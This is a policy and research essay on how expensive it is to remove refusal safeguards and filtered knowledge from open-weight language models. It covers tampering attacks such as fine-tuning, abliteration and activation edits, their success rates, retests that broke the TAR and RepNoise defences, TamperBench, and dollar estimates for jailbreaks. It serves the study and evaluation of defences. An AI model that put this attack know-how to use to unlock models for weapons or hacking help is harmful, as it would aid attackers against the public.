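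There is less reason to hope that increasing a model's size will protect its refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that the number of attempts an attacker needs did not necessarily increase between one and eight billion parameters.

### Agents and the skill barrier

Removing safeguards can take time and expertise as well as computing power. The NPR story reports that stripping out guardrails used to require a lot of both, but has recently become far easier. Abliteration and the tools built on it explain much of that change. AI agents could also make harder attacks easier, such as restoring filtered knowledge, which involves preparing data, running the training and working out why it failed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards among the ways that language models add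 to biological risk.

Suppose an attack requires three tasks that would each take a skilled person a few hours, and an AI agent completes each one without help half the time. The agent would complete all three on the first try only one time in eight. With four attempts at each task, the chance of completing all three rises to 82 per cent, assuming that failures are independent and easy to spot. Spotting failures is difficult, particularly when the attacker must judge whether a model's answers about a dangerous subject are true. Agents therefore weaken the skill barrier more for running the training than for checking the resulting model.

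A closed model might refuse an attacker who asked for this kind of help, or the attacker might lose the account. The alternative is an open model that is some months behind the closed ones. The help also costs money, but it lets attackers buy expertise they once had to have themselves or recruit, and the price will probably fall.

### What the delay is worth

One can accept all of this and still want the barrier because it delays misuse. During the delay, software companies can fix vulnerabilities, laboratories can develop vaccines, and governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials. A safeguard that fails after three years would have served its purpose if these defenses were in place by then.

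Copy protection offers some evidence that a temporary barrier can be useful. Biddle and colleagues reported that these systems typically lasted for months to years, and DVDs sold extremely well even though people had broken their protection. But a film studio only needs most of its customers to keep paying. Delaying the spread of weapons knowledge is much less useful if a few people get past the barrier early, and it helps only if defenders use the extra time.

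How long a barrier needs to hold depends on the danger. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 per cent of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reports. Software companies can often fix a known flaw quickly, so even a few months' delay would protect people who install updates. Preparing for a new pathogen takes longer, and some of that work has no obvious end date.

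On present evidence, refusal safeguards delay attackers very little. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were on sale within weeks, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss. Filtering the training data delays attackers longer if they have to pay for material to train the model on, which O'Brien and colleagues roughly guessed would cost tens of thousands of dollars. If good material costs $30,000 and gets cheaper at the same pace as hardware, an attacker with $10,000 would have to wait a little over three years. But the delay ends once somebody publishes a collection of suitable papers, which is as easy to share as a model.

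A developer also has to plan for the delay early. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, looked for a way to remove an ability after an evaluation had flagged it. They used the programming language Perl as a harmless example and tried to remove it from an eight-billion-parameter model without damaging the model's Python or Bash. Five of their narrowest edits succeeded, but all five edited models recovered at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples. The more durable methods work during pretraining, so a developer has to decide what is dangerous months before there is a finished model to test.

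Withholding the weights also delays attackers, and more reliably, as long as no rival releases a comparable model. In the meantime, the developer and legitimate users go without the benefits of the release. A safeguard is the better way to get a three-year delay only if removing it is expensive enough to stop attackers for that long. At the rates above, removal would have to cost at least $27,000 to stop an attacker with $10,000, and much more to stop a richer one.

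## Cost thresholds for deciding whether to release a model

The $27,000 figure assumes an attacker with $10,000 to spend, so a developer worried about richer attackers would need a higher figure. A developer could also compare the cost of removing the safeguards with the cost of retraining, the price of whatever the attacker would use instead, or the amount the model would save the attacker. Or it could ignore removal cost and judge the model as if the safeguards were gone. In July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company could freely publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another considered that model too dangerous to release.

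### The attacker's budget

The simplest threshold is a sum of money that a particular kind of attacker doesn't have. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), defined five classes of attacker, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. Each definition describes the most an attacker in that class could put into a single operation. The last column below gives how much removal would have to cost now to remain unaffordable to such an attacker for three years, if the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year and nothing else changes.

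| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget | Removal cost needed today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | $2,700 |
| Lone professional | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | $27,000 |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | $2.7 million |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, one year | $10 million | $27 million |
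| Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | $2.7 billion |

RAND made these classes to work out how well a company must guard secret weights against theft. It excluded public models, because protecting one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download another. The skills in the definitions, such as breaking into networks and recruiting insiders, are of little use for retraining a model. A developer who borrows the classes can keep the budgets but needs to reconsider the skills. The budgets may also have to cover wages. Spread over 100 people for a year, $10 million is $100,000 each, which leaves little for computing.

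An absolute sum is easy to understand, and a developer can compare it directly with the estimated cost of an attack. It also lets a company treat its open and closed models consistently. A company that spends heavily to stop criminal groups from stealing a dangerous model would undo that work by publishing an equally dangerous one that the same groups could unlock for $25.

One person can remove a safeguard for everybody by publishing the tampered model, so a cost threshold should be based on the budget of the richest attacker who might do so. That budget is hard to guess, and cost estimates are also least reliable for the richest attackers. RAND warns that state agencies reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the attack from scratch. The same probably applies to tampering, because a team that has gathered dangerous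 material and learned to train one model on it can reuse the material and skills on the next.

Many models also can't meet the thresholds in the lower rows of the table. Removing a safeguard can't cost more than retraining the model, so no safeguard on a model that cost $10 million to train could stop an attacker with $10 million.

### A percentage of the retraining cost

A threshold set as a percentage of the retraining cost avoids that last problem, because a developer can in principle meet it for a model of any size. It also limits how much an attacker gains from downloading the model.

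But a percentage can stay the same while the sum of money behind it collapses. Suppose a regulator requires 10 per cent, and a developer wants to release a model that cost $10 million to train. Removing its safeguards must cost at least $1 million, which is as much as the criminal group in RAND's table can spend. Now suppose that training gets 4.2 times cheaper each year, the rate used earlier for hardware and algorithms together. Its algorithmic part, a threefold gain, is roughly what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for language models between 2012 and 2023. Four years later, an equally capable model costs

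$10 million ÷ 4.2⁴ ≈ $32,000

to train, and the regulator would accept a safeguard that costs about $3,200 to remove. A lone professional could afford that. The new model can do everything the old one could, and it meets the same 10 per cent rule.

The rule is correct about the additional danger from a release, since a stronger safeguard would achieve little once anybody can train such a model for $32,000. But a regulator whose aim was to keep the ability away from lone attackers could not tell from the percentage that this aim had failed.

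The choice of percentage is also arbitrary. A figure of 100 per cent has a clear meaning, because at that level downloading the model gives the attacker no advantage, but there is no similar reason to prefer 10 per cent to 5 or 20. Because the required barrier depends on the training cost, a developer that halves the cost of training the same model also halves the barrier it has to build.

### The attacker's next best option

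Attackers can switch to a different open model, so a developer could require that removing a model's safeguards cost at least as much as using the cheapest equally useful alternative. A release that met this threshold would not make it cheaper for attackers to get the same capabilities.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison when it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. It did so because it could not meaningfully intervene after the release.

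The approach can justify a long series of small steps. Suppose ten developers in turn release a model that is 5 per cent better than the best public one on some measure of dangerous ability. Each can argue that its release makes little difference, but the tenth model is 63 per cent better than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of small releases doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level.

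A careless competitor can also set the standard for everyone, because once it publishes a capable model with weak safeguards, every other company can cite that model as an existing alternative. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the comparison at a certain date, so that later releases don't count as alternatives. But that would sometimes block a release that added no risk.

### What the model saves the attacker

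A model is only one part of an attack. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs a laboratory, materials, time and practice. A computing bill of $25 is trivial compared with these, and even a bill of several thousand dollars might not deter anyone.

The size of the whole project is not quite the right comparison, though. What matters is how much of that cost the model would save. Let L₀ be the cost of the project without the model, L₁ the cost with an unlocked copy, R the removal cost and B the attacker's budget. The release makes the project affordable for attackers whose budgets satisfy

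L₁ + R ≤ B < L₀

and there are no such attackers if R is at least L₀ − L₁. The threshold is therefore the amount the model saves.

For example, suppose a project costs $900,000 without the model and $600,000 with it. If removing the safeguards costs $25, the release helps attackers with budgets between about $600,000 and $900,000. A removal cost of $200,000 narrows that range to between $800,000 and $900,000, and a cost of $300,000 eliminates it. Attackers with more than $900,000 could have carried out the project without the model.

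This is the only cost threshold that depends directly on the harm in question, but it requires figures that hardly anyone has. A developer would have to estimate the cost of a secret weapons project with and without help from a model that nobody has yet used for such a project.

The attacker may lack know-how rather than money. Wallace and colleagues tested models on troubleshooting experiments and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then introduced mistakes for the models to diagnose. If an attacker could never get such help elsewhere, the project would be impossible without the model at any price, so L₀ would be infinite and no removal cost would be high enough.

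Hacking needs no laboratory, so the model can account for much more of the total cost. But attackers still face obstacles other than money. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system.

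### Judging the model without its safeguards

In the last approach, which sets no cost threshold, the developer removes the safeguards itself and decides whether the altered model would be acceptable to release. The developer doesn't have to predict what removal will cost, and the decision still holds if somebody later finds a cheaper attack on the safeguards.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company made several altered versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They trained one to stop refusing requests and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

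Wallace and colleagues used the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, as the level of ability that would count as too dangerous. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, with creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking it.

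Further training easily removed the safeguards, bringing refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. On a test of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

In the other biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other main tests, and about the same on average across four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

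It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests, it beat DeepSeek R1 with web browsing by about three to five points. On most biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

Extra training made little difference to hacking performance. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in the hacking tests, so an attacker would have had to spend effectively nothing on removing refusals for those tasks. The case for release therefore depended on the model's limited hacking ability.

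According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small and wrote that their results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI therefore used both an absolute limit on ability and a comparison with existing models, and neither assumed that the safeguards would survive tampering.

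### How far the gpt-oss method can be trusted

Outsiders can't check where OpenAI set its threshold. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR had asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

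This matters because o3, the main point of comparison, was close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except the one about mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought that test was especially important to whether a model would count as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. Without published criteria, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much a somewhat better score would have changed the decision.

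The method also relies on a budget. Testing the model "without its safeguards" means testing it after an attack of a certain size, and a richer attacker might get further. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. Wallace and colleagues also did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, and they acknowledge that doing so might have increased the model's abilities further.

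The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were not fine-tuned for harm, so their worst-case abilities were higher than their scores suggest.

Another objection is that the approach gives developers no credit for good safeguards. It treats a model that costs $10 million to unlock the same as one that costs $25. This matters little for now, because safeguards are cheap to remove from most of the models that researchers have attacked. It would matter much more if someone built a safeguard that withstood attack, because the developer would have no reason to pay for it.

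The approach also allows fewer releases as models improve. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, which would put open models of similar ability in the first half of 2026. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can write working browser attacks, which suggests that open models have moved well beyond gpt-oss in hacking. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then probably need new methods, including ones that stop users from training a model for certain tasks. If a model would be too dangerous once altered, its developer has to withhold the weights or show that altering it would cost an attacker enough.

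### Legal thresholds for modified models

Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for changes to a model to determine who is responsible for the changed version. Neither of the rules below requires a safeguard to survive an attack of a given size.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider has to document the modification, have a copyright policy and summarise the data used. If the original belongs to the most capable class, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", the new provider also has to assess and reduce those risks. If the original compute can't be found or estimated, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

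According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is meant to be high enough that most fine-tuning falls below it, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify large models.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute would be far too high as a test of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used one part in 1,800 of the pretraining compute, so an attacker could use almost 600 times as much and still stay below the threshold. The Commission's underlying concern is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to that, because removing refusals can change the risk a great deal with very little compute.

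Another part of the guidelines comes closer to judging a model without its safeguards. A company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk and so should not be in the stricter class, but the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as the reason. It treats them only as ways of managing the risk. This applies to open models too, because the Act's exemptions for open-source releases don't cover models with systemic risk.

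California's legislature passed a different rule, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model, with whoever fine-tuned it as the developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the prices used earlier for O'Brien and colleagues' model, that many operations would cost about $60 million, so the operations threshold would have been harder to reach than the cost threshold.

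Below those limits, the original developer's duties extended to modified copies. Its testing had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. It could not release a model if the model or a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by supporters of the bill, points out that developers could still release covered models openly after safety tests.

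The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care and to consider any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. That makes the figure resemble an attack budget, but the bill did not require safeguards to withstand $10 million of fine-tuning. A developer could also have complied by showing that the model was harmless even when altered.

SB 1047 accounted for the attacker's next best option by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than models covered by the bill. A developer could therefore have pointed to a textbook as an alternative source, but not to a competitor's large model. This restriction would have prevented much of the gradual escalation described above. A California Assembly committee analysis of a later bill describes amendments under which developers would include capability thresholds in their safety protocols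 and disclose when a model exceeds them.

### A release decision with conflicting answers

A hypothetical case shows how far the thresholds can differ. A company has an open-weight model that cost $50 million to train. It filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and estimates that restoring this knowledge would cost $400,000, mostly for specialists and good material. The restored model would exceed the company's limit for dangerous help with biology. A rival's open model is about as useful for the same purpose and costs $30,000 to unlock. As in the earlier example, the attacker's project costs $900,000 without any model and $600,000 with an unlocked one.

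| Threshold | Removal cost required | Decision at $400,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep out a lone professional for three years | $27,000 | Release |
| Keep out a criminal group for three years | $2.7 million | Withhold |
| 10 per cent of retraining cost | $5 million | Withhold |
| Attacker's next best option | $30,000 | Release |
| What the model saves the attacker | $300,000 | Release |
| Model judged without its safeguards | No cost is high enough | Withhold |

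Some rows matter more than others, so the company can't decide by counting them. A criminal group with $1 million could pay the $400,000 and publish the unlocked model. Everyone else could then get it for free, so the release decisions based on the lone professional and on the attacker's savings would no longer be justified.

How much harm that would do depends on the rival's model, which attackers can already unlock and use to carry out the project for $630,000. A free copy of the company's model would lower the cost only to $600,000, and it would not lower the cost at all if an unlocked copy of the rival's model is already in circulation. The company could reasonably release its model in that case, provided it had tested altered versions of both models and found them about equally useful to an attacker.

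If the rival's model were no real help, publishing the company's model would lower the cost of the project from $900,000 to $600,000. The company should then withhold the weights, or first build a safeguard that a group with $1 million can't afford to remove.

All three release decisions also depend on the company's own estimate that an attack would cost $400,000. If somebody found a $20,000 attack, the decision in every row of the table would be "withhold".

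## Testing a claim about removal cost

One $20,000 attack would disprove the company's estimate of $400,000, but no number of failed attacks would prove it. A successful attack shows that removal costs at most so much, because anyone can repeat it for that price. A durability claim, which states that a safeguard survives a named class of attacks up to a named budget, means that removal costs at least so much. Failed attacks support such a claim only as far as the testers tried:

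removal cost = min over all attacks ≤ min over the attacks that have worked so far

Testers can observe only the right-hand side, which falls whenever somebody finds a cheaper attack and never rises. (A mathematical proof could set a minimum for some class of attacks without relying on anyone's attempts.)

Chance makes failed attempts weaker evidence than they seem. If an attack works in one run out of five, a tester who makes five runs will still see all of them fail a third of the time. After n independent failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the attack's success rate is below

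1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every run of an attack fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 95 per cent after one run, 45 per cent after five and 5 per cent after about 60, assuming the runs are independent. Even a 5 per cent success rate is good enough for many attackers. If each run costs $25, they will need 20 runs on average to succeed, at a total cost of $500.

A claim that removal costs a lot is also expensive to test. Testers who spend $5,000 learn almost nothing about whether a $400,000 attack would work. Cost curves help only a little, because a curve that stays flat up to $5,000 may rise soon afterwards. The developer can make testing cheaper by giving testers what an attacker would have to buy, such as specialist training material, and counting its price towards the attack budget.

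### The parts of a durability claim

A developer might write, "Our model is tamper-resistant, and its safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning." Nobody could show this to be false, because if a critic removed the safeguards by editing the weights, using better data, or making the model slightly less capable, the developer could answer that the claim didn't cover that kind of attack.

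A checkable claim settles those points in advance. Here is how the company with the $400,000 estimate might put it, with invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks | Fine-tuning of any kind, editing the weights, altering activations, and combinations of these |
| Budget for each team | $400,000: $50,000 for computing (about 17,000 hours on an H100), $100,000 for material, and $250,000 for four specialists working three months |
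| Data | Anything public, plus whatever the team can buy or commission |
| Success | More than 50 per cent on a private test of weapons-related biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent |
| Capability kept | At least 90 per cent of the released model's score on a general test |
| Testers and date | Two outside teams with the final weights, finishing in November 2026 |
| Result | Neither team succeeded, and the best score was 41 per cent |

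The list of attacks matters because a safeguard that resists one kind may fail against a cheaper one, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found with attacks that need no training. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning can still make a useful claim, but must limit it to fine-tuning.

The budget appears in several units because no single unit is enough. Chip rental prices change, so a figure in dollars goes out of date faster than one in chip-hours. A count of training steps leaves out any work the attacker does before training. Rosati and colleagues define the attacker's minimum budget in training updates, and they ask for a separate figure for that earlier work if the minimum is meant to cover compute.

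Casper and colleagues found a large gap between developers' test results and outsiders'. Papers that propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, even the best have so far resisted only several hundred training steps. This gap could arise without dishonesty, because people who have spent a year building a defence may put less effort into breaking it.

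*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests that a defence should count as successful if the defended model, after an attack, is no more harmful than the ordinary safety-trained model was before any attack. A looser threshold would require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper accepts the looser threshold as an early research goal but doesn't count meeting it as a real defence.

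A developer should also report results for the paper's other three conditions. Stability, the requirement that protection leave the model about as capable, compares the protected model M\* with the original M:

g(M\*) ≈ g(M)

where g is a score on a general test. The protected model should not have become easier to jailbreak, either. Tests of generalization, which is how well the defence copes with unseen harmful data, can use new examples of the same kind or, in a harder version, a different kind altogether, such as dangerous questions and answers when the developer trained only on toxic text. PATCHER generalized poorly, since it lost most of its advantage when the attacker changed the data.

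Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the protected model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as the original:

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Here t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of steps the two models need, and ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would want to know the actual difference.

### How small changes overturned published results

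Even a fairly careful claim can fail when someone repeats the test. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise and TAR, chosen because their developers had clearly stated what they were defending against. They attacked the defended models the developers had published, using only the kinds of attack the developers had considered.

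The original test of RepNoise used the harmful training examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues could reproduce that result, but when they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the results varied from run to run. For two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

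TAR had the same weakness. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks on its biology safeguard failed completely and that a third raised the model's test score to only about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine the order of the data and other chance details. The best run of every attack scored above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before TAR. An attacker could therefore break the safeguard for at most five times the cost of a single attack that had seemed to fail.

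Both development teams had written their own programs for the simulated attacks. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training program from Hugging Face, the attacks became more reliable. Small changes to the training settings had a similar effect.

One problem was the standard format of the biology test, which failed to detect knowledge that the first published TAR model still had. In that format, the model did no better than guessing, even before anyone attacked it. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies, it scored above 45 per cent.

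TAR's developers later released a second version without this fault, after finding biology texts among the data that was supposed to preserve harmless knowledge. But the new model often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5 per cent on a school mathematics test, compared with 74 per cent for the original model. It also answered more harmful requests outside biology, 19 per cent on one test, up from 4 per cent. It therefore failed the stability condition in *Immunization* on both capability and safety.

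Qi and colleagues also object to TAR's developers summarising their results as an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 were versions of one method using the same data, and only two were of a type that reliably broke the safeguard. Suppose, for example, that 26 attacks leave a model at 27 per cent and two restore it to 65 per cent. The average is about 30 per cent, which looks close to guessing, but an attacker will use one of the two that work. Developers who claim durability should therefore report the worst result for the defender.

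Attackers also don't always need harmful data to remove a safeguard. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions, and training on ordinary text with no weapons-related biology restored much of what TAR was supposed to have removed. A developer who assumed that attackers would need dangerous material would have overestimated the cost of both attacks.

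Two broken defences don't show that every defence will break, and Qi and colleagues accept that methods like these may still raise an attacker's costs in some cases. Their retest was possible only because both teams had published their models and code. A developer who publishes neither may look more successful because nobody else can test its defence.

### A common set of attacks

*TamperBench* tries to make such comparisons fairer by putting every model through the same nine attacks: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning (which stand in for accidents), six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on the model's activations. For each attack on each model, a program tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful. An automated grader scores the model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

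A setting counts only if it lowers the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the program would sometimes choose a badly damaged model. The most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B it found had dropped from 59 to 18 per cent on that test, so its compliant answers would probably have been little use to an attacker.

The main study covered 21 models with up to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published after defending them with TAR, circuit breaking, CRL, LAT and ReFAT. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 while staying within the capability limit. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

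TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than CRL did. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on the general test, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. CRL left general ability intact. It made almost no difference to malicious attacks but reduced the harm from accidental ones.

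The researchers then built seven defences themselves (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, TAR and T-Vaccine) and applied each to three models with eight billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, but the models were still harmful after the attacks.

A further experiment shows how much a claim of resistance depends on the attacker's budget. The researchers adjusted Booster to resist a weakened attack that used a short training run and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, the defence cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster might be useful against a small amount of harmful data in an otherwise innocent project, but a developer who tested only the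 weak attack and claimed "resistance to harmful fine-tuning" would be badly wrong.

*TamperBench* tested refusals but not data filtering, which has a better record of resisting tampering. It included only two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, and both were about as easy to alter as the small ones. Its scores measure harm rather than cost. No attack took more than 40 runs to find, which implies an upper bound on cost, but a developer would still have to work out the price of those runs.

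### Ratings for safes and smart cards

Other industries rate how hard their products are to break into. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Other ratings allow more time or add tools such as cutting torches. Only the time that tools are at work on the safe counts, so the rating measures effort and excludes time spent resting or changing tools. The rating specifies the assumed attacker, their tools and how long the safe should withstand them, and it guarantees nothing else.

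The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has a more detailed system for hardware such as the chips in bank cards. A laboratory tries to break the product, then gives each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the product and equipment it requires. The total is called the attack potential. A product passes at a given level if the laboratory finds no successful attack that scores below that level's threshold. For smart cards, evaluators score discovering an attack separately from repeating it.

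The format of these ratings suits open-weight models well. Both specify an attacker and a budget, and in both cases outside experts try to break the product. Scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition is especially useful here because an altered model is easy to share.

Attacks on open weights would score very differently from attacks on chips. An attack on a chip earns points if it needs secret design documents or destroys many chips. An attack on open weights would get almost nothing for either, since the whole design is public and an attacker who ruins one copy can start again with another. Equipment would add points only for the largest models. Most of the score would have to come from time and expertise, and AI agents are reducing how much of both an attacker needs.

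A 15-minute rating is useful for a safe because an alarm may bring the police before the time is up, but nobody interrupts an attacker working on a private machine. The burglar also needs another 15 minutes for the next safe, whereas one successful attack on a model works on every copy. A time rating for a model would therefore mean little until somebody converted it into a cost, and the rating would need a date because a cheaper method might appear the following month.

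### Rewards as evidence of cost

A developer could also estimate what removal costs by offering to pay outsiders for it. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. Schechter argued that this cost can be measured from the start of testing until the product is retired, and that publishing it would let makers of secure software compete on security. In the market he designed, a software company offers anyone who finds a flaw a reward that changes over time. If the reward starts low and rises until someone claims it, the final amount is a rough estimate of the cost to break.

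A reward could test a safeguard in the same way. If someone claims it, they reveal an attack, and the amount of the reward is an upper bound on the removal cost. If no one does, the amount suggests a lower bound, because anyone who could have removed the safeguard for less had a reason to do so.

How strong that suggestion is depends on the competition. Suppose a team expects to spend c on finding an attack and has a chance q of being the first to claim the reward R. The search is worth the money only if

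q × R > c

If ten equally good teams compete for a $100,000 reward, each has at most a one-in-ten chance of winning and should give up once it expects to spend more than $10,000. An unclaimed reward then suggests that removal costs more than $10,000, not more than $100,000. With a single team, the chance of winning, q, could be close to 1, but the evidence would depend on that one team's skill.

Ozment (2004) analysed Schechter's market as an auction and described some fundamental problems with it. With any rising reward, a team that has a working attack may wait for a better price, so the final amount can be well above what the attack cost.

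A more serious weakness is that the people who matter most may stay silent. Someone who has removed a safeguard will claim the reward only if it is worth more to them than keeping the secret. A criminal group with plans for the unlocked model, or an intelligence agency, may value the secret far more. HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes, says in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that buyers who want software flaws for attacks can outspend those who want to fix them. The post discusses a proposal by security expert Dan Geer for the government to buy up flaws at six-figure prices, which Geer thought would work only if flaws were scarce. Ways of removing safeguards don't seem scarce at present, as several attacks in *TamperBench* worked on the same models.

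Rewards for tampering are also risky, because the winner ends up with a harmful model and a public contest might teach many losing teams how to make one. Inviting only vetted teams is safer, but it excludes unknown hobbyists, one of whom might have found the cheapest method. An unclaimed reward is therefore useful as supporting evidence, but weak if the developer has little else.

### Dollar estimates for closed models

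There are already public estimates of what it costs to get past the safeguards on closed models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that got harmful help with at least 75 per cent of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. The attacks used the companies' ordinary programming interfaces and did not change the weights, so the results are not removal costs, but the method of turning failed attacks into a dollar figure is still relevant.

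They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques, and an expert assembled 500 more.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

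The estimates combine three things:

cost ≈ price per attempt × jailbreaks tried × attempts per jailbreak

A simulated attacker screens each jailbreak on a few requests and tests it thoroughly only if it does well. Two models never failed, so the number of jailbreaks an attacker would have to try against them is unknown and may be infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore used the same statistics as in the example of repeated failures above. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. An attacker would then need to try more than 300 on average, so the price of trying that many is an estimate of the minimum cost of an attack.

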